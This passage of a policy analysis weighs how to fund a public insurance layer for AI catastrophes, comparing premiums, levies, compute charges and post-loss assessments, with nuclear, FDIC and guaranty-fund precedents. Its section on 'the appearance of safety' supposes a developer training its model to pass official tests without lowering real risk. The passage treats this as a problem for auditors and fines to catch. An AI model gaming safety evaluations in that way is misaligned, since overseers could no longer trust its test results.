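A recoupment formula can also leave taxpayers with a loss by design. The Congressional Budget Office compares two hypothetical terrorist attacks in 2022, each causing $50.4 billion in insured losses. The first affects a small group of insurers, and the Treasury pays $31.2 billion. The second spreads the losses across many insurers, whose deductibles absorb more, and the Treasury pays $13.3 billion. With the 40 percent addition, TRIA would require surcharges of $32.9 billion after the first attack, a gain to taxpayers of $1.7 billion before interest. It would require only $7.8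 billion after the second, a loss of $5.5 billion. A failure of a widely used AI model would be closer to the second case, with losses spread across many insurers.

Legislators may also decide not to collect, a risk that both GAO and the Congressional Budget Office see. The FDIC collected its special assessment after the 2023 bank failures, but Congress cancelled $16 billion of flood insurance debt. Any amount the state waives falls on general taxpayers, including people who have never used AI, instead of the payers named in the statute.

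Victims bear whatever exceeds the public layer's limit. If an AI disaster caused $70 billion of damage, the developer, its insurer and the industry pool would pay $15 billion and the state $40 billion, leaving $15 billion uncovered. Dividing the money in proportion to claims would give each victim about 79% of their losses. Paying claims in the order they arrived would compensate early claimants in full and leave nothing for people whose injuries took longer to appear.

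### Today's customers and later ones

A charge before a loss falls on people who use or invest in AI now, while a charge after a loss falls on those who do so later. If the example industry stays the same size and the disaster comes after 50 years, nobody pays under recoupment until then, and developers or their customers pay $5.6 billion a year for the next ten years. A business that first buys AI in year 51 may help pay for losses caused by a model that the developer withdrew before the business existed.

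Yearly premiums spread the burden more evenly only if the Treasury has agreed to bear the loss. With a fund backed by Treasury loans, the first 50 years of premiums would cover $10 billion before interest, and later payers would owe the remaining $30 billion. With contingent claims, which nobody repays, customers would keep paying $200 million a year.

The best argument for charging later users is that there may be more of them and they may be richer. If AI sales had grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, the $5.6 billion bill would take only 0.56 percent of revenue. But sales might collapse after the disaster. Premiums also buy today's users coverage in years without a loss, as home insurance does for homeowners whose houses don't burn down. If today's users pay nothing, they get cheaper AI while somebody else carries the risk.

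A premium can also overcharge current customers. If the state collected $2 billion a year to build a fund quickly and no disaster happened for a decade, they could have paid up to ten times the expected loss, and later customers would inherit a $20 billion reserve. To be fair over time, the premium should match each year's expected loss, and the state should pass on no debt afterwards. But if officials underestimate the risk, today's users pay too little and future taxpayers make up the difference.

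## What each charge rewards and discourages

A charge can make an AI disaster less likely by changing what developers do. A developer decides how carefully to build and deploy its models, how large to make them and how much to sell. A charge influences one of these decisions only if the decision changes how much the developer expects to pay.

### The reward for care

Suppose developer D in the example industry could halve its yearly chance of causing the $40 billion loss, from 0.05 to 0.025 percent, by spending $5 million a year on testing and security. The public layer's expected cost would fall by 0.025 percent of $40 billion, or $10 million a year, so the measure is worth twice its price. D, however, will compare the $5 million with its own reward, which is

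D's expected payment at 0.05 percent − D's expected payment at 0.025 percent.

If D takes the measure, an accurate risk-based premium drops from $20 million to $10 million. D saves the full $10 million and comes out $5 million ahead after paying for the measure. D owes $2 million under a revenue levy and $10 million under a compute charge whether or not it takes the measure, so it gets no reward under either.

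With an assessment after a loss, the reward depends on D's share of the bill. If the Treasury collects $56 billion and divides it by revenue, D owes 1 percent, or $560 million. Cutting the annual chance of owing that by 0.025 percentage points saves D an expected $140,000 a year. If the disaster would bankrupt D anyway, the assessment adds no reward.

The table also shows how much more D would expect to pay if it trained or sold more. Its figures are based on the assumption that D buys 1 percent of the insurance that developers buy.

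| Charge | Reward for halving D's risk | Cost of 10²⁴ more FLOP of training | Cost of $1 million more in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate risk-based premium | $10 million | The expected loss it adds | The expected loss it adds |
| Revenue levy | Nothing | Nothing | $2,000 |
| Compute charge | Nothing | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Assessment divided by revenue | $140,000 | Nothing | About $2,800 |
| Surcharge on insurance policies | About $200 | Nothing | Nothing |

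An assessment rewards large developers far more than small ones for reducing risk. Developer A owes 60 percent of the bill, so halving its own risk would save it $16.8 million a year in expected payments and save the public layer $20 million. Developer A's savings would be 84 percent of the public layer's, compared with 1.4 percent for Developer D if it reduced its own risk.

Dividing the bill by risk would not always solve the problem. D could shrink its share by becoming safer, but if C caused the disaster and failed, D would still owe about $4.3 billion with the safety measure, compared with $8 billion without it. A company that could raise only $2 billion would go bankrupt in both cases.

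Without any charge, D has as little reason to take care as any judgment-proof firm. If its owners would lose $2 billion in a disaster, halving the chance of one is worth only $500,000 a year to them.

The public layer can weaken such reasons through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. In the earlier example of a layered loss, the responsible developer pays only the first $100 million from its own funds. Suppose that without the layer, A would have to pay the top $40 billion itself and could afford to. Halving its risk would then be worth $20 million a year to A. Once the state pays that $40 billion and charges a flat levy, A no longer saves that $20 million by halving its risk. D's incentive changes much less, because D could never have paid more than a small part of the loss.

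In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects moral hazard to be worst in compensation funds that levy a flat charge, such as the oil spill fund with its per-barrel tax. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A public AI layer could try to recover its spending from the developer responsible, as the oil spill fund does, but it would recover little from D.

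### Training less and selling less

Flat charges can still reduce danger by reducing activity, but the effect is small at the rates in the example. If developers passed on the whole 0.2 percent levy and the elasticity of demand were 1.1, customers would buy 0.22 percent less. If danger fell in proportion, the public layer would save $440,000 a year. The compute charge makes training 1.4 percent more expensive. If developers responded by training 1.4 percent less, the saving on the same assumption would be $2.8 million, compared with $10 million from D's one safety measure.

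A compute charge also taxes precautions that use compute. If D's $5 million measure consisted of extra training to make its model refuse dangerous requests, D would owe about $71,000 more. That is too little to change D's decision, but it adds to the cost of a precaution the charge should encourage.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two critics of AI insurance, doubt that insurers can judge how risky a particular AI company is. They expect premiums to depend on easily checked facts such as the company's size and sector. Trout replies that even such crude premiums would discourage activity, which matters if competition leads developers to release products too quickly and too widely. The same defence would apply to a revenue levy, but only at a rate many times higher than 0.2 percent.

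### Would developers police one another?

An assessment gives each developer a financial stake in its rivals' safety, which a fixed levy does not. If D caused the disaster and failed, A would owe 60/99 of the $56 billion. D's safety measure would therefore save A about $8.5 million a year in expected payments, B $4.2 million and C $1.3 million. A could pay for the entire measure and still gain $3.5 million.

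Friedman bases the case for shared liability on this stake, and argues that even moral hazard can then be useful, because developers who suspect their rivals of growing reckless have more reason to pressure them. But such a stake leads developers to police each other only under certain conditions.

Developers must be able to see how safe their rivals are. A can test D's released models as any customer can, but it can't inspect a model that D is still developing or the security around D's weights. Friedman suggests that developers could agree to outside audits, but D would have to accept them and would worry about what its competitors might learn.

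Developers must also be able to act on what they find. A could offer D money or safety software. Friedman notes that such software is hard to profit from, because one company's use doesn't prevent another's and rivals can copy it, so developers now invest too little in it. Shared liability would give A a reason to develop it and give it away. But if D refused to delay a dangerous release, A could not force it to. The developers would need a mutual that could withdraw D's cover, or a regulator willing to act on their complaint.

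Antitrust law must allow all this. US courts judge many agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass, but would add an explicit exemption to the statute to remove doubt. If the exemption were broad, A and B, with 90 percent of the industry's revenue, could agree on an expensive standard that drives D out of business without making anyone safer.

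Finally, A gains enough in the example to act alone only because it is so large. If the industry had ten developers of equal size and one of them could take D's measure, the measure would save each of the other nine about $1.6 million a year. So none of them would pay $5 million for it alone, and each would hope that another did. They could split the cost, but they would have to agree on each developer's share and enforce the agreement.

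### Peer inspections in the nuclear industry

American reactor owners have shared liability for one another's accidents since 1975. Trout points out that they didn't create a mutual insurer or an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Shared liability alone didn't produce the expected policing in those four years, but this was a weak test because each owner risked only $5 million per reactor, a small sum compared with the value of a nuclear plant.

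After the accident, the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Its evaluation teams include staff from other companies' plants. INPO keeps the teams' reports confidential, but it can take its concerns to a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown, according to slides that CSIS published. Each year it also shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

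INPO meets most of the conditions for policing. Inspectors can see inside the plants. Owners can hardly leave the work to others, because they must belong to INPO to buy insurance from the industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. A bad rating can raise an owner's premium or reduce its cover. If that isn't enough, the regulator can revoke a licence. Trout recounts that INPO once got two top executives at a plant owner dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulator. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

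Safety improved, though it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, published by the industry's trade association, NEI, reports that every INPO and NRC performance indicator improved over twenty years and that modelled risk at a range of plants fell by a factor of three to seven. These figures have no comparison group, and regulation, equipment and operators' experience also changed over the same period.

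The owners' motive also seems to have had little to do with the retrospective premium. "We sink or swim together," one nuclear official told Claims Journal (2010), which traces that belief to Three Mile Island. An accident at one plant turned the public and regulators against all of them, and no owner could insure against that. AI developers may already share the same exposure, even without an assessment. A $56 billion bill would strengthen their motive, but they would still need an organization like INPO.

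A shared reputation can also lead companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence of failings at both companies began to emerge. Trout relays an account that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, to avoid further damage to the industry's image. AI developers facing a joint bill would have a more direct reason to hide such evidence, since it could help show that a developer was liable.

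Another difference is that AI developers compete for customers. In 1979 most reactor owners sold electricity in their own territories, so they lost nothing by teaching one another. An AI developer that shared what it knew about making models safe might help a rival win its customers.

### What insurers did under shared liability

Friedman's proposal copies state guaranty funds, through which insurers pay a failed competitor's claims, so evidence on how insurers responded to those funds is directly relevant.

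*The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* (Bohn and Hall, 1999) describes how state guaranty funds cover the cost of insurer failures. Every state except New York collects the money only after an insurer fails. Each surviving insurer owes a share based on its premiums in the state, regardless of its risk, and most states cap the yearly bill at 2 percent of those premiums. Many states also let insurers recover part of the cost through tax credits. Safe insurers therefore help pay for the failures of reckless competitors, but the caps and tax credits keep the amount small.

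States adopted these funds at different times between 1969 and 1982, so researchers could compare insurers before and after adoption. *Guaranty funds and risk-taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997) is the best-known comparison. The working-paper version (Mayers, Lee and Smith, 1996) found that property and liability insurers held riskier investments after a state adopted a fund. The increase was statistically significant only for shareholder-owned insurers, not for mutuals. Because adoption dates differed, a nationwide change is less likely to have caused the increase. If shared liability had led insurers to restrain one another, risk should have fallen, or at least not risen.

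Bohn and Hall compared each of 135 property and casualty insurers that became insolvent between 1987 and 1995 with four surviving insurers of similar size. More than 35 percent of the failed insurers had increased their premium income by over half, after inflation, in the two years before failure. The share of survivors that had grown that fast was less than half as large.

Long-tail policies, such as liability cover, bring in premiums years before the insurer has to pay most claims. A struggling insurer can therefore use them to borrow from its customers, who have little reason to worry if a guaranty fund backs the policy. The fast-growing insurers that failed raised the long-tail share of their business from 31 to 70 percent. The share barely changed at fast-growing insurers that survived or at slow-growing ones that failed.

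This pattern fits moral hazard but doesn't prove it. Bohn and Hall acknowledge that the same insurers might have taken the same risks without guaranty funds, because many people who buy car insurance know little about an insurer's finances. Christopher McGhee, commenting on the study, added that some customers have never heard of the funds and that about half the states forbade agents to mention them.

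Newer evidence suggests that the funds have little overall effect on how customers respond to an insurer's risk. Deng, Leverty and colleagues (2025), in *Market discipline and government guarantees*, tested this using differences in what states guarantee. They found an exception when the rating agency A.M. Best downgraded insurers from A−, a key threshold for buyers. Those insurers' business without a state guarantee then grew more slowly than their guaranteed business.

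Together these studies give little support to the idea that a shared bill is enough to make competitors police one another. They don't rule it out for AI, because a 2 percent cap and tax credits leave insurers with much less at stake than A's $33.9 billion if D failed, and because state regulators, not the guaranty funds, are responsible for preventing failures. Supervision seems to help. Among the failed insurers that Bohn and Hall studied, those in states with 10 percent more examiners were about 2 percent less likely to have grown recklessly fast.

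### When insurance reduces harm

Trout sets out a two-step test for when insurers' involvement makes accidents rarer despite moral hazard. The first step is to ask what already leads companies to take too little care. They may be judgment-proof, expect a rescue, underestimate rare events or fear that a competitor will overtake them. The more such problems there are, the more an insurer could do to improve companies' care. The second step is to ask whether the insurer would make the effort, which depends on the policyholder, the kind of risk, the insurer and how competitive the insurance market is.

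By this test, insurance is most useful against rare catastrophes that harm people who aren't the company's customers. A company already has a reason to fix a faulty product because its customers can take their business elsewhere, but bystanders can't. Large policies also justify more effort from the insurer, because one that could lose billions on a single policyholder can't wait for claims data to accumulate.

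Trout applies the test to frontier AI and concludes, to his surprise, that being judgment-proof is probably not the industry's biggest problem. The largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim, which is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Smaller developers might not survive such a claim, but Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash. Competition for the market seems to matter more, as does the fact that safety research costs a lot at the start and helps competitors who didn't pay for it.

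If that is right, even a perfect risk-based premium would correct only part of the problem. D would take the $5 million measure to save $10 million, but not if the measure also delayed a product by three months and cost D $50 million in sales. An insurer could refuse to cover D until it took the measure. The Treasury could do the same only if the law let it set conditions as well as collect the charge.

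Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate requiring a few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have no independent reason to object to the parent's plans. The mandate would push them towards the kind of mutual described earlier, with a compulsory pool of insurers as the fallback. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost D 12 to 20 percent of its revenue. Trout expects a mutual to be cheaper, however, and would consider smaller requirements for smaller developers.

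The evidence behind the test is uneven. Trout cites studies in which insurance reduced large pollution accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, and others in which it did little to reduce small, frequent pollution or made it worse. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. The application to AI rests on theory and analogy, and Trout works for AIUC, a company that would benefit from a mandate.

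### Distant bills and expected rescues

A developer pays a premium this year but may never have to pay an assessment, and its managers may care little about a bill that arrives after they have left. D has about a 0.2 percent chance of causing a disaster during a manager's four years in the job. A premium makes part of that risk a cost in each year's accounts.

Discounting shrinks the reward further. Under an assessment, A's reward for halving its risk is $16.8 million a year if it values a dollar in ten years as much as a dollar now. If A's investors want a 20 percent return and the Treasury collects in ten yearly payments, starting a year after the loss, the reward is worth $7.0 million. If A also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Congress will cancel the assessment, the reward falls to $3.5 million. Halving the risk would lower an accurate premium by $20 million.

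Economists call the expectation of a rescue "charity hazard". The government might lend money to a failing developer because the economy depends on its models, or pay for the emergency response and never recover the cost. Trout observes that fear of a regulatory backlash weakens this expectation. A developer can't count on a rescue if it expects an angry Congress to shut it down after a disaster.

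Premiums also have a timing problem. D must pay for its safety measure immediately, but its premium falls only when officials recognise the improvement. If that takes three years, D spends $15 million before its premium falls. A company close to running out of money might not be able to wait that long, and the premium itself leaves it with less to spend on safety.

### Paying for the appearance of safety

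The state can't observe D's true chance of causing a disaster, so a risk-based premium rewards D for lowering the official estimate, whether or not the true chance falls too.

Suppose D could spend $1 million on impressive documents and on training its model to pass the official tests, and so convince the state that it had halved its risk. D's premium would fall by $10 million, for a net gain of $9 million, compared with $5 million from the real measure. The danger would stay the same, and the state would collect $10 million too little every year.

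If auditors caught the pretence before granting the discount, D would have wasted its $1 million. The real measure would become the better choice if they caught the pretence more than 40 percent of the time. A fine would lower that threshold, but it would be higher if auditors sometimes failed to notice real safety work.

Insurers have this problem even with their own money at stake. Trout cites research showing that some insurers did more to help employers avoid discrimination lawsuits than to prevent discrimination, and that cyber insurers directed clients to lawyers who kept damaging findings hidden. There is less to gain from such tactics under strict liability, where a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it wasn't careless. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers can improve safety, but they too concede that an insurer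 who can't model a technology's risks can't reward good behaviour effectively.

Friedman's formula is based on quantities such as compute and revenue, which are harder to fake. Friedman intends it to reward safety, but D's testing and security would not change any of those quantities, so the formula would reward D for being smaller instead.

The state could instead make particular precautions a condition of operating, much as cyber insurers refuse to cover companies without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). D would then have to take the $5 million measure even if a flat levy funded the public layer. Officials would need to know which precautions work, but not whether D's chance of disaster was 0.05 percent or 0.025 percent.

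## Firms that enter, leave or stay below the threshold

A public layer would have to work for decades, and the companies paying for it would change over that time. Some would enter the market after a disaster, or after others had already filled a fund. Others would leave, merge or reorganise to pay less.

### A newcomer and an old debt

Suppose again that C has caused the $40 billion loss and failed, and that the Treasury is collecting $5.6 billion a year for ten years from A, B and D. If the bill is divided in proportion to revenue, each pays about 6.2 percent of its revenue. Three years later a new developer, E, enters with revenue of $10 billion a year. If the law includes E, the rate falls to 5.5 percent and E owes about $0.55 billion a year. By the end of the ten years, E will have paid $3.9 billion for a disaster that happened before it sold anything. If the law exempts E, E has a cost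 advantage of about 6 percent of revenue over A, B and D.

How unfair it is to charge E depends on who bears the cost. If developers can pass the whole charge on to customers, E can raise its prices as its competitors do and loses little. Exempting E would then give it a large extra profit, because it could match its competitors' prices and keep the difference. If developers can't pass the charge on, E's investors would be paying for C's failure, and some would put their money elsewhere.

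An exemption for newcomers also works better with a fixed base. If the law set each developer's share using sales from before the disaster, much as the FDIC did with deposits, A's bill would not depend on its current sales, and the exemption wouldn't help E undercut A. But A would have less money to spend on new models. If the law took a percentage of current sales instead, A would owe 6 cents on each extra dollar and E would owe nothing, so customers would have a reason to switch to E.

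American savings institutions once faced a disadvantage of this kind. The FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024) gives the rates for two insurance funds, one for banks and one for savings institutions. During 1996 the safest banks paid nothing, while the safest savings institutions paid 23 basis points, or $2.3 million a year on $1 billion of deposits. Any institution that could move deposits from the savings fund to the bank fund had a good reason to do so. That year the savings fund also charged a special assessment of 65.7 basis points, nearly three times the annual difference in rates. From January 1997 the safest institutions in both funds paid nothing.

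Developers A, B and D could hardly settle their debt in one payment. At 4 percent interest, ten yearly payments of $5.6 billion have a present value of about $45 billion, which is half their combined annual revenue.

A compromise is to charge E for its own risk but not for C's disaster. If E has a 0.10 percent chance per year of causing a $40 billion loss, it would pay an annual premium of $40 million, or 0.4 percent of its revenue, while the older developers repaid the debt. Friedman would bill "all other firms in the industry" after a catastrophe but does not set a rule for firms that enter while the others are still paying.

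### Joining a fund that others have filled

Now suppose that no disaster has happened. The four developers have paid 2 percent of revenue for ten years, the fund has reached $20 billion and the state has stopped charging. E enters, receives the same cover as the others and pays nothing.

Around 2000, American banks complained that new banks were benefiting from a deposit insurance fund they had not paid into. At the time, the law barred the FDIC from charging most sound banks while the fund held more than 1.25 percent of insured deposits. A 2001 FDIC report found that 92 percent of the industry was paying nothing and that more than 900 banks chartered in the previous five years had never paid. According to the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *Deposit Insurance Reform Options* (2000), one problem the FDIC wanted to address was the perception that large new banks could "free ride" on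 earlier contributions. New deposits also lowered the ratio of the fund to insured deposits. For every $10 billion of them, the fund needed another $125 million to keep the ratio at 1.25 percent, and if the ratio fell too low, older banks would have to help restore it.

A buy-in fee would make E contribute to the existing fund when it joins. The simplest fee would charge E the same share of revenue that the fund holds for the industry. The fund holds $20 billion, or 20% of the industry's $100 billion in revenue, so E would pay 20% of its own revenue, which is $2 billion. That is slightly too much, because $2 billion of what the other firms paid, equal to their expected losses over the ten years, was for cover they have already had. The other $18 billion was saving for the future, and E's fair share of that is $1.8 billion.

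Few new companies could pay 18 percent of a year's revenue in advance. E could spread the fee over ten years at 1.8 percent of revenue and pay 0.2 percent for current cover. The total of 2 percent is the same rate the others paid in their first ten years. But A, B, C and D all paid at the same time, so none of them had an advantage, while E would pay when its competitors paid little or nothing.

If the state had always charged only the expected loss, E would owe no buy-in fee. Each year's premium would have paid for that year's cover, and any money left in the fund would be there because losses had happened to be lower than expected.

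Another remedy is an experience period, during which new members pay more. The FDIC's current schedule sets an initial rate of 9 basis points for small banks in the best risk category that have been insured for less than five years. Established small banks have initial rates starting at 5 basis points, and an adjustment can lower the final rate to 2.5. The riskiest banks in both groups have an initial rate of 32 basis points. The FDIC (2008) announced an earlier version of the experience period for 2010, with exceptions for some new banks, including those owned by established ones.

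An experience period suits a company whose risk is hard to judge because it has no record, but it raises too little money to replace a buy-in fee. If E paid 80% more than its $40 million premium for five years, the extra would total $160 million, less than a tenth of $1.8 billion.

Individual accounts would deal with both firms that enter and firms that leave. Each developer's savings would stay in its own name, and it could withdraw the balance some years after leaving. A would have $10.8 billion in its account, D would have $180 million and E would start with nothing. All the accounts would still have to be available to cover a disaster caused by any developer, because D's $180 million would cover little of a $40 billion loss that it caused. The state would also have to delay withdrawals, or A could take out more than half of the fund while people were still using its models.

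Existing schemes return money to the members that paid it. Arceneaux and colleagues list premiums and refunds under the nuclear insurers' "industry credit rating plan". Only the banks that paid will receive any credit for over-collection after the 2023 bank failures, according to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection*.

### The line where the charge begins

A state may want to exempt small developers, because collecting from them takes a lot of work and raises little money. But an exemption can make growth expensive. Suppose the charge is 6 percent and the threshold is $1 billion of revenue. The table compares charging developers above the threshold on all their revenue with charging them only on the revenue above it.

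| Developer's revenue | 6% of all revenue | 6% of revenue above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.99 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1.01 billion | $60.6 million | $0.6 million |
| $1.43 billion | $85.8 million | $25.8 million |
| $10 billion | $600 million | $540 million |
| $60 billion | $3.60 billion | $3.54 billion |

In the middle column, a developer that grows from $0.99 billion to $1.01 billion gains $20 million in sales and owes $60.6 million. If its profit margin is 20 percent, it earns $200 million just below the threshold. Above the threshold it keeps 14 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, so its revenue must reach $1.43 billion for it to earn $200 million again. It might turn customers away or delay a product to stay below the threshold. At the ordinary levy's 0.2 percent rate, it would need to grow by about 1 percent to make up the loss, so the jump matters mainly when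 the state is recovering money after a disaster.

In the right-hand column, the jump disappears because only the revenue above the line bears the charge. This costs the other payers little. Exempting the first $1 billion of revenue at A, B and D shrinks the base from $91 billion to $88 billion, so the rate needed to raise $5.6 billion a year rises from 6.2 to 6.4 percent.

The FDIC used this design when it excluded each banking group's first $5 billion of uninsured deposits. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2023), the FDIC expected 48 groups with more than $50 billion in assets to pay 95.3 percent of the total. Most commenters supported the scope of the charge, including the exclusion.

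The threshold also has to rise with inflation, or it will gradually cover smaller companies. The FDIC's June 2026 proposal would index its new $30 billion boundary between small and large banks to inflation. Some banks reclassified as small could owe more under the small-bank formula, so the proposal would let them keep their previous formula for eight quarters (Sullivan & Cromwell, *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule*, 2026).

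### Large models with small sales

A revenue threshold exempts a start-up that trains a dangerous model before it has many customers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would leave a similar gap in its safety rules. To count as a "large frontier developer", a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but earned $40 million would not meet the definition.

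A charge for the public layer could apply to companies that pass either test. A start-up that used as much training compute as D would owe $10 million a year under the example's compute charge. Its investors could afford that, since it would already be spending about $700 million a year on training chips. They might not be able to afford a compute-based share of the bill after C's disaster, which was $330 million a year for D. The state could let such a company postpone part of the bill until it had revenue, and accept the risk that the company would fail first.

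Developers of open-weight models pose a different problem, because a developer can close while people continue to run its model. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would keep the developer strictly liable for five years after release. The liability would cover reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use of the model, including versions that others had altered. This liability would not help victims much if the developer had no money.

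The state could collect five years of premiums when the developer released the model. For D, with a yearly chance of 0.05 percent, that would be $100 million. A commercial developer might pay it for the publicity and influence, but a university probably couldn't. The charge could therefore stop some harmless releases that would have lowered prices for everyone. It would be easier to justify if it applied only to models that showed dangerous abilities in tests. Even then, five years of premiums would not cover harm in the sixth year, when copies would still be in circulation.

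A levy on sales to domestic users would also apply to foreign suppliers. If a supplier has no local office, its business customers could pay the levy themselves, as they often do with value-added tax on imported services. Recovering money from a foreign developer after a loss is harder, because a developer facing a large bill could stop selling in the country and leave few assets behind. The state would therefore need to collect premiums or collateral from it in advance.

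### Splitting and merging

Any exemption for small companies gives large ones a reason to split. If every company's first $1 billion of revenue were exempt, A could split into 60 subsidiaries with $1 billion each and pay nothing. The FDIC prevents this by giving each banking group a single $5 billion exclusion. In its example, three banks in one group have $50 billion, $40 billion and $10 billion of uninsured deposits, and they share the exclusion in proportion to those deposits, deducting $2.5 billion, $2 billion and $0.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act also counts a developer together with its affiliates.

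Nuclear regulators found a gap of this type, though nobody had created it to save money. Insurance requirements are different for reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts. In 2011, NRC staff asked what would happen if a plant had several modules that were each below that size but together produced more than 100 megawatts. They were concerned that the plant's insurance and indemnity might not cover all the claims from an accident.

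Congress decided to combine slightly larger modules, so a plant made up of modules of 100 to 300 megawatts counts as one reactor for retrospective premiums if its total capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A plant with six 120-megawatt modules would therefore owe at most about $158 million after an accident. If each module counted separately, the plant could owe $948 million, even though it would be smaller than many single reactors.

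A bank that buys another must pay whatever the acquired bank still owes on its special assessment, and it keeps the benefit of both banks' $5 billion exclusions. The FDIC left the deposits of three banks that failed in 2023 out of the calculation because it didn't want to discourage buyers.

An AI law could make the same distinction. Whoever bought a solvent developer would take on its remaining payments, while a buyer of C's models and data centres in bankruptcy would not take on C's $40 billion debt. However, a developer's value lies largely in its staff and model weights, so a competitor could hire D's researchers and license its models without buying D. D would still owe the payments but have little business left to fund them. To prevent this, the law would have to make whoever takes on the models and customers liable for the payments, as well as whoever buys the shares.

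### When payers leave

If some developers stop paying, the state must either collect less or charge the others more. Suppose the Treasury resets the rate each year to raise $5.6 billion from the revenue that remains. Some customers respond to the charge by moving to exempt suppliers or using less AI. The table shows what happens if A, B and D together lose 3 or 5 percent of their original $91 billion in sales for each percentage point of the charge.

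| Year | Rate if sales fall 3% per point | Sales left | Rate if sales fall 5% per point | Sales left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | $74.2 billion | 6.2% | $63.0 billion |
| 2 | 7.5% | $70.4 billion | 8.9% | $50.6 billion |
| 3 | 8.0% | $69.3 billion | 11.1% | $40.6 billion |
| 4 | 8.1% | $68.9 billion | 13.8% | $28.2 billion |
| 5 | 8.1% | $68.8 billion | 19.8% | $0.8 billion |

In the milder case, the rate settles at about 8.1 percent. In the other, each increase drives away so many customers that almost nothing is left to charge by the fifth year. Once the response exceeds a threshold just above 4 percent per point, no rate can raise $5.6 billion. These responses are invented, but large ones are plausible if customers can easily switch to an exempt newcomer or a free model.

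A cap on the rate would stop the spiral. With a 5 percent cap, sales in the worse case would fall to $68.3 billion, and the charge would raise $3.4 billion a year. The Treasury would recover its $40 billion with 4 percent interest in about sixteen years. Spreading payments of the same present value over twenty years would have a similar effect. The Treasury would need $3.3 billion a year, and the rate would settle at 4.8 percent. But more newcomers would arrive before the debt was paid, and each would reopen the argument about E.

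The nuclear scheme has a cap of this kind. Owners owe at most about $158 million per reactor, however many reactors remain. If 20 of the 95 reactors left, the industry's layer would shrink from about $15 billion to $11.9 billion, and victims and Congress would have to deal with the missing $3.1 billion. Closing a reactor doesn't always end its owner's duty to contribute. According to the NRC, 94 of the 95 reactors are operating. The other, Unit 1 at San Onofre in California, has closed but still belongs to the scheme.

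The FDIC was stricter with banks that wanted to leave. It first proposed that a bank giving up its deposit insurance should stop paying the special assessment when its cover ended. In the final rule, it required such a bank to pay the whole remaining assessment at once, so that no bank would leave to avoid the charge. On the same terms, A would owe $25.8 billion if it left the AI industry after three of its ten payments. That would deter a healthy company from leaving, but it could bankrupt one leaving because it was short of cash.

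### Do the charges protect incumbents?

Critics can argue that these charges favour established developers in several ways. A risk-based premium takes 2 percent of D's revenue and 0.07 percent of A's. A buy-in fee of $1.8 billion would add substantially to the cost of entering the industry, given that the FRONTIER Act defines a "very large" developer as one that spends at least $10 billion over three years. If developers could get cover only through a mutual, its members might use the admission rules to keep E out. Trout and colleagues want a mutual to be independent enough of any one member to act as a check on the industry, which would be difficult if A supplied 60 percent of its income.

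There is also an argument that a public layer helps small developers most. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant insurance. Without a public layer, a cautious customer might choose A over D simply because A could pay a larger claim. A percentage levy on sales takes the same share from both, and exempting the first $1 billion of sales would spare D altogether. If only the firms that survived a disaster paid for it, the charge would even favour newcomers.

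The evidence on concentration suggests that regulators should take the critics' concern seriously. Trout and colleagues estimate that three providers support over 80 percent of deployments. That implies a score of more than 2,100 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. But deployments are an imperfect measure of sales, and Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among leading models, which suggests that newcomers can still win customers. A levy of 0.2 percent is unlikely to change that, though a large buy-in fee might.

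Established developers would have a strong interest in the choice. If E helped to repay the debt from C's disaster, A would save about $370 million a year. But if E took $5 billion of A's annual sales, A would lose $1 billion a year in profit at a 20 percent margin. A would therefore gain more from an entry fee high enough to keep E out than from E's contributions.
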